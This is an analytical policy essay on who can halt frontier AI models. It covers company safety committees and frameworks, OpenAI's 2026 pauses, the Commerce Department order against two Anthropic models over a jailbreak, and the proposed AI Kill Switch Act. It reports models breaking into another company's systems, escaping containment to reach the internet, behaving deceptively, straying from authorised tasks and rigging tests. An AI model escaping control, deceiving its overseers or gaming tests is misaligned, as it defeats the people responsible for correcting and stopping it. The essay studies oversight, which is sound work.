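The board committee has more power than the framework suggests. OpenAI began as a charity, and in October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The original nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets, agreed not to oppose the change in return for 20 concessions. The concessions to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and the attorney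 general signed on 27 October.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviews each of the concessions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings.

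Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. The 2011 bank guidance called for this kind of proof. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it intervened over serious dangers or missing paperwork.

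Its independence is also fragile. By September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only the nonprofit. Ten months later, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

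The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to help oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is unpublished, so outsiders cannot see which decisions count as "safety and security".

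The groups are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. They infer from safety failures that OpenAI may have broken its promise to put the mission first, but a company can make bad safety decisions with good motives. Their complaints about staffing and secrecy are more convincing because OpenAI could easily answer them by publishing the documents. The attorneys general can do more than complain, since they meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and the agreement with California lets its attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

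### Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's councils

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, they decided after staff had written one report on what the model could do and another on its safeguards. Before going ahead with deployment, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

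Anthropic has a trust in place of a controlling charity. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose a majority of the directors. They could replace directors who tolerated reckless releases, but that is a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest any of the three companies comes to having a named person who can block a model. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. A co-founder who leads the science has the rank and knowledge that bank supervisors want in a validator, but not the independence, because such a person has helped to build the model and gains if it sells.

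Anthropic changed the trigger in February 2026, when it published version 3 of the policy. It no longer promised to hold a model back whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Instead, it promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic argued that if the careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right about competition, but the change leaves the officer with a weaker rule to cite when colleagues want to go ahead.

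Google DeepMind spreads the decision over several committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review the company's plans for a model near a dangerous threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Once a model reached a threshold, the company could make it generally available only after an internal governance body judged its safety case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

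Requiring a safety case is a strength, because the staff who want to release the model must argue that it is safe. The choice of who judges that argument is less satisfactory, because company executives lead the two DeepMind councils and the framework did not make clear which of the three bodies would make the final decision. DeepMind also has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust above these bodies.

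### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's several halt decisions in 2026 are the best available test of how in-house halt powers work under pressure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the July incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August.

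The threshold prompted a halt, as intended, but the framework did not set conditions for resuming. OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, and it had not revised the document since April 2025 when Astra approached the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The company therefore had to choose its safeguards while the training run was paused, and judge for itself whether they were good enough. Not For Private Gain is right to object to this order of events, because people set stricter conditions when they do not yet know which product the conditions will delay.

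The next pause was longer. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and closed the gap in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that a kill switch had failed. If so, OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the model and a warning from its monitors, but for a time lacked working equipment to stop it. OpenAI again decided alone when it was safe to resume.

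While that pause was under way, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

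Of these decisions, the shelving is the strongest evidence for internal authority. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a crowded market, though no regulator had ordered it to. Outsiders could not easily check the grounds because the model was unreleased, but they had little reason to doubt them, since a company rarely invents a safety problem to delay its own product. OpenAI's November release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a Critical rating for cybersecurity needed more outside scrutiny, because the company's commercial interest and its safety verdict both favored release.

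### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The company now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. Before employees can use a model with access to company systems, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would catch it if it did not. Public release requires further tests, and staff also examine the alerts raised while employees used the model.

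According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman conceded in September that frameworks such as OpenAI's had focused on finished models and neglected what happens during development. The staged reviews fix this weakness, which is important because a model can do damage long before anyone decides whether to sell it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the most precise of the new measures, a central system that tracks the computing jobs that run models across the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds. The system also halts output if it breaks down, which is the right default for a safety device.

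However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene, and most of the delay may come earlier. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes the procedure at the start of September. Automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An engineer who was still unsure after 30 minutes and then pressed the button would stop the model 30 minutes and 35 seconds after the alert, and the button would account for about 2 per cent of that delay. If no alert came, the speed of the button would not matter.

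OpenAI has since shortened this chain for the most obvious danger. EconoTimes reports that if a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. The 30-minute rule was sensible in one respect, because it told staff to stop when in doubt, guidance that the passengers at Davis station lacked even though they had a button.

Safety cases are at an earlier stage. On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI was already producing "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expected to increase a model's abilities significantly. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) continues. But it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north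 star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The paper's account is more believable than Altman's, because a reactor's safety case rests on physics that engineers understand well, while a developer often learns what a new model can do only by training it.

A safety case also needs a reader who is free to reject it. If the same executives commission the case, review it and approve the run, the process may still improve their thinking, but it does not separate the developer from the adjudicator.

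### What outsiders could check

OpenAI has made some of its safety problems public. In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the July incident on the same day that OpenAI released its own technical report. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for employees to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Outside parties also test its most capable models before public release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

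But OpenAI still decides what most people see. Employees can flag an incident for possible publication, and if they disagree about whether to publish it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. That group also recommends the safeguards, so it would be deciding whether to reveal failures of measures it had recommended. When two members of Congress asked about the July incident, OpenAI wrote back about its plans for automatic shutdown but did not supply the logs, according to Constantin.

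California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, naming both the corporation and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) sums up the charge as stonewalling.

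These are one side's allegations, and a company facing a lawsuit may have legitimate reasons to limit what it hands over. But if they are even roughly correct, they are a bad sign for any outside oversight. Bonta had a signed agreement with OpenAI, regular meetings with its leaders and the power to issue subpoenas, and still felt he had to sue to get the facts. The sub-postmasters also needed a lawsuit to see Fujitsu's error log. Bonta's suit could eventually create a kind of external halt authority, because it asks a court to order safeguards, but courts take months, and both of OpenAI's pauses were over within two weeks.

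### How the written rules score

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for internal and external oversight among the features that company frameworks share. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how firm the companies' promises are, which METR's list does not show. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk.

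They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave each a weight. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. They then scored the frameworks of twelve companies against every criterion, giving supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgments.

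Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent on governance.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. If there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 20 while another scored 20 and 60, their averages would be 50 and 40. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80 and 60, for an average of 70. Across the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance.

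The governance gap of 55 points was the widest of the four, and it is the hardest to excuse. Companies scored low on risk analysis partly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of frontier models, but they can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three other companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

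Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. An adjudicator would find it hard to rule that a company had broken a commitment only to consider such steps.

The scores measure documents, as the researchers acknowledge, and the documents may not match practice. An officer whose role is well described might never stop anything, and OpenAI's two pauses would not raise its score unless it wrote the relevant rules into its framework. The scoring also involves judgment, and another team might weight the 65 criteria differently. The gap between 20 and 75 per cent is wide enough that considerable disagreement about the scores or weights would not close it.

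Anthropic has since published a third version of its framework, and OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, only in some cases, to models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

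The difference matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the older promise to stop development at the Critical threshold until safeguards are ready. The new document also states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, while the older one commits the company to work with them on testing. Even if OpenAI intends to keep all its old promises, a law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules, without setting a minimum standard for those rules, gives every company a reason to promise less.

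### Should the company hold the switch?

Someone inside the company must be able to stop a model. An outside regulator could not have reacted to the September alert as fast as the people watching the monitors. Insiders can also see models that nobody outside the company has, and they know which odd results are familiar glitches. The Boeing inquiry found that knowledge was similarly concentrated among Boeing's employees. Requiring a regulator to approve every pause would make AI less safe, because engineers might wait for permission.

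These advantages apply mostly to stopping, and they are much weaker reasons to let the company alone decide when to resume. A halt may have to happen within seconds, on incomplete evidence, but resuming can usually wait a few days while someone else reads the evidence. The pressure to get back to work is also strongest when the company is deciding whether to resume. OpenAI's pauses lasted ten days in August and eleven in September, long enough for an outside reviewer to have examined at least the main safeguards.

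Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to state publicly who can stop a system and who answers for letting it run, but do not ask it to give up its internal powers. The statement must name a decision owner, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that somebody else can verify, and identify a stop that the company has either used or tested under independent observation. They would also accept an admission that the company has done neither.

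By this standard OpenAI does fairly well on stops, since it has used them and published the dates. Kolter's two formal delays are also the kind of figure the paper calls for, although it gives more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge than to how many systems stopped. OpenAI does worse on names, because "OpenAI leadership" does not identify a person and the public record attributes the pauses to the company. Anthropic identifies an officer by name and title, but its public documents contain less about when that officer last refused something. Google DeepMind's councils are the kind of committee the paper warns against, where it can become unclear who is responsible.

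If a company names one person, it could pick a junior employee to take the blame, or that person could become so cautious that nothing useful gets approved. To prevent both problems, Rosenbacke and colleagues say the person must be senior, and a later review should judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, even if it turned out badly. Otherwise, they warn, the person could act like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They also want objections to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it. Few people at a fast-growing AI company fit that description, because most employees own shares in it.

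Competition is a harder problem for their proposal. A named officer who says no at one company cannot stop the others, and Anthropic gave that reason for softening its policy. One company could still publish a name and a date on its own, because doing so is easy and does not oblige anybody to slow down. The lack of obligation also limits what this step can achieve.

Joseph Wallace argues for a different change inside the company, which is to have safety reviewers report to someone outside the product team. This resembles the bank rule that validators should not work for the developers. A safety reviewer whose manager has a launch date to meet will find it hard to recommend a delay, however good the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the executives who are also responsible for the products. The company could let the group take a rejected recommendation directly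 to Kolter's committee and give the committee a few full-time staff to study it. That would preserve the speed and expertise of an internal system while making warnings much harder to suppress.

In 2022, according to press reports, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of this from an employee, not from Altman. With a direct line to the directors, staff could have raised the alarm as soon as they knew. But Microsoft was the deployer, so the directors would still have needed a contract that let them require Microsoft to stop.

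## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone, though it had wanted to keep them running. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law.

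Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic built and ran. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic equipped it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. The government issued the order because it believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past such safeguards.

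| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends the letter, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
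| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### From Amazon's report to the letter

The concern came from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order came about 24 hours after the discovery. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had tested the claim before the order was issued. Amazon's motives are hard to read because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but also competes with it.

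David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused, as Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on the Friday. It required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

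The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export rules to take the model away from everybody. This is plausible, because one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer defences, which American hackers threaten as much as foreign ones.

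### Who accepted the repair

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list of partners covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations could also use the model.

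For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, tested both the old and new safeguards. This is better than letting the developer judge its own fix. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so one department ordered the halt, tested the fix and accepted it. CAISI's verdict, that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", is also public only because Anthropic reported it.

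Nobody has published what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The official who spoke to Axios tied the return to the government's own defences, while Anthropic emphasised the classifier. Lutnick cited "significant progress" (Fortune, 2026), but he also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June the company promised officials earlier access to its future models, teams of staff for shared government priorities and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this may make later models safer, but none of it fixes a jailbreak in Fable 5. Without conditions of return set in advance, it is impossible to tell how much of the bargain addressed the jailbreak and how much was a concession to get a product back on sale.

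### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular customers. Lutnick's letter instead applied to every foreign national in the world. When members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June, they had to rely on public accounts and outside experts for the letter's legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

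Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports for military-intelligence use by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for the letter, which did not distinguish between users by country or occupation and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

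Under either provision, the government still has to show that using the model counts as exporting it. Suppose a French student in Boston types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the student never receives the model's source code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In a 2016 rule, the department said that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service these rules do not cover.

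The government could reply that a model's answers reveal the model. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

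Rozenshtein describes a more promising theory, under which a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. On its own, this theory would justify blocking dangerous answers but not cutting off every foreigner from every answer. The government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote use of American technology, so its members evidently doubted that existing law went that far.

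The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides something of vast importance. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the department's legal theory, so the department could use it again.

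### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had chosen a voluntary system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

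The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several weaknesses. A developer can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the danger, and the order does not itself define a covered frontier model. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days for review, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, but Trump dropped it after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down.

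R Street also argues that the order bars mandatory licensing and that the June letter therefore contradicted it, but the order's text is weaker than that. Section 3(c) says only that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers. If export law covered Fable 5, Lutnick was free to use it. The practical problem was that agencies had until 1 August to develop the test and set the threshold, so on 12 June there was no official standard for deciding whether Fable 5 was too dangerous.

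### The argument for acting at once

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If Amazon's researchers could get past them within days of the release, criminals and foreign intelligence services might do the same. The government can reverse a halt, but a hospital or power company can't undo an attack by installing a patch afterwards. Waiting for conclusive proof would have left the model online in the meantime.

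Secrecy is also justified because a detailed public explanation of the jailbreak could have taught others to use it, and intelligence about who was likely to try would be even more sensitive. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic had also helped make the government's case. It had kept the first Mythos model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

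### The argument about evidence, threshold and appeal

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was real but trivial. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of either ability. R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

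Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while it was privately valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public, so it had a strong incentive to make the problem look small. The comparisons show that weaker models could find the particular flaws Amazon reported, but not what the same technique might have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but only an independent party with access to the model could confirm that.

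The objection to the procedure holds whoever was right about the jailbreak. Secrecy can justify keeping a technique from the public, but it is a poor reason to tell the developer so little, because the developer has to fix the fault. Rozenshtein warns that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers best able to fix it. Lutnick set out no threshold, and the public letter and statements describe no way to appeal. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's permits, the regulator published its grounds and offered the company a hearing.

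Anthropic's complaint about the missing threshold has some merit because jailbreaks are common. If researchers reported 20 narrow jailbreaks of a popular model in a year, and each report led to an 18-day halt, the model would be offline for 360 days. Anthropic warned that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", which follows if, as the company says, every frontier model has jailbreaks of this kind.

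It is also hard to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but that did not make Mythos 5's users any more dangerous, because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted.

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism. He took this position before the letter arrived, so it was not an excuse invented in response, although it is easy for a company to support a regulator that doesn't exist yet.

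On balance, a brief halt on incomplete evidence was defensible on 12 June, as grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had been after its second crash. Keeping Fable 5 offline until July without a written finding is much harder to defend. CAISI should have needed a few days at most to check whether other public models could reproduce Amazon's results, and the answer would have shown whether the halt was worth continuing.

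Since then Anthropic has started to draft a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The government could cite a shared scale when it orders a halt. But these companies all sell AI models or host them for others, and if they wrote the scale alone, they could set the threshold for a serious jailbreak high to suit their own interests.

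### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

The government had given Anthropic an order, but it only asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back on similar terms the same day, so only approved organisations could use either model.

Delaying a model before its release does far less damage than withdrawing it afterwards. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6, while Legion told the court that losing Anthropic's models was making its business less viable. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* cites British lawmakers who said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

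OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models after, by the government's account, turning down a similar request that same week. A voluntary delay is also harder to review, because it leaves no order for a customer to challenge or a court to examine.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government an explicit halt power. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The terms below come from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917.

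The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

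The trigger is a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
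- Its developer or operator loses control of it, which includes any case where it pursues a goal they did not intend.

A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and decide whether a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order any response proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance and report the order to Congress. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

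Under the bill, if the Secretary shuts down a model, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer within that time counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

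The order has no time limit. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must prove before its model can run again, or who should test the repair. Congress would make the halt lawful but leave the model's return to service to private negotiation, as in June.

In other respects the bill is a clear improvement on Lutnick's letter. It names the official who decides, defines the trigger, preserves the evidence and guarantees access to a court. The public would still see little of that evidence, because the bill exempts companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws.

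### Too narrow and too broad

The trigger would probably have missed both of the summer's best-known incidents. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody has shown that it caused harm. The Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that both facts may put it outside the bill. OpenAI could argue that an agent attacking another company is still in a test, though the victim would probably disagree. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a test ends once a model escapes its controlled environment.

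The loss-of-control clause has the opposite problem. A coding agent that rigs a test to make its work look finished is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and AI agents do this fairly often. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company might therefore find a covered incident almost whenever they needed one. The response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was, and the first to rule on the company's petition.

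Events before the June order make abuse a realistic worry. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop limits on their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, and a government trying to ruin the company would have had little reason to lift the order within three weeks, as the administration did. But because the order came without written reasons, retaliation can't be ruled out. R Street warns that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it finds inconvenient.

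Halting models too often would do harm even if officials were honest. Businesses that fear losing a model overnight will pay for backups or avoid the best American models. Maldonado adds that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, which no American official can recall. She would let the government restrict an American model only after showing that its dangerous ability is not already available elsewhere. This test is sensible for a case like Fable 5, where the dispute was about whether the ability was available elsewhere. It would be a bad rule for a model that was resisting shutdown, because the existence of other dangerous models is no reason to leave that one running.

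Some critics reject a mandatory switch altogether. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. A central shutdown mechanism is an attractive target for attackers, so it would need strong protection, but a company without a working switch would be worse off in a real emergency. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu observes that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

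The bill had 12 cosponsors by late October, two of them Republicans, according to *AI Kill Switch Act* from the bill tracker PRIA. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and had not had a vote. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### Deadlines for the government

Rasser proposes a new security review agency whose emergency power would put the burden of proof on the government. The agency would have 72 hours to check a claimed threat before imposing a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and issued a written decision within 30 days. The agency could require a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and would order a shutdown only for acute threats.

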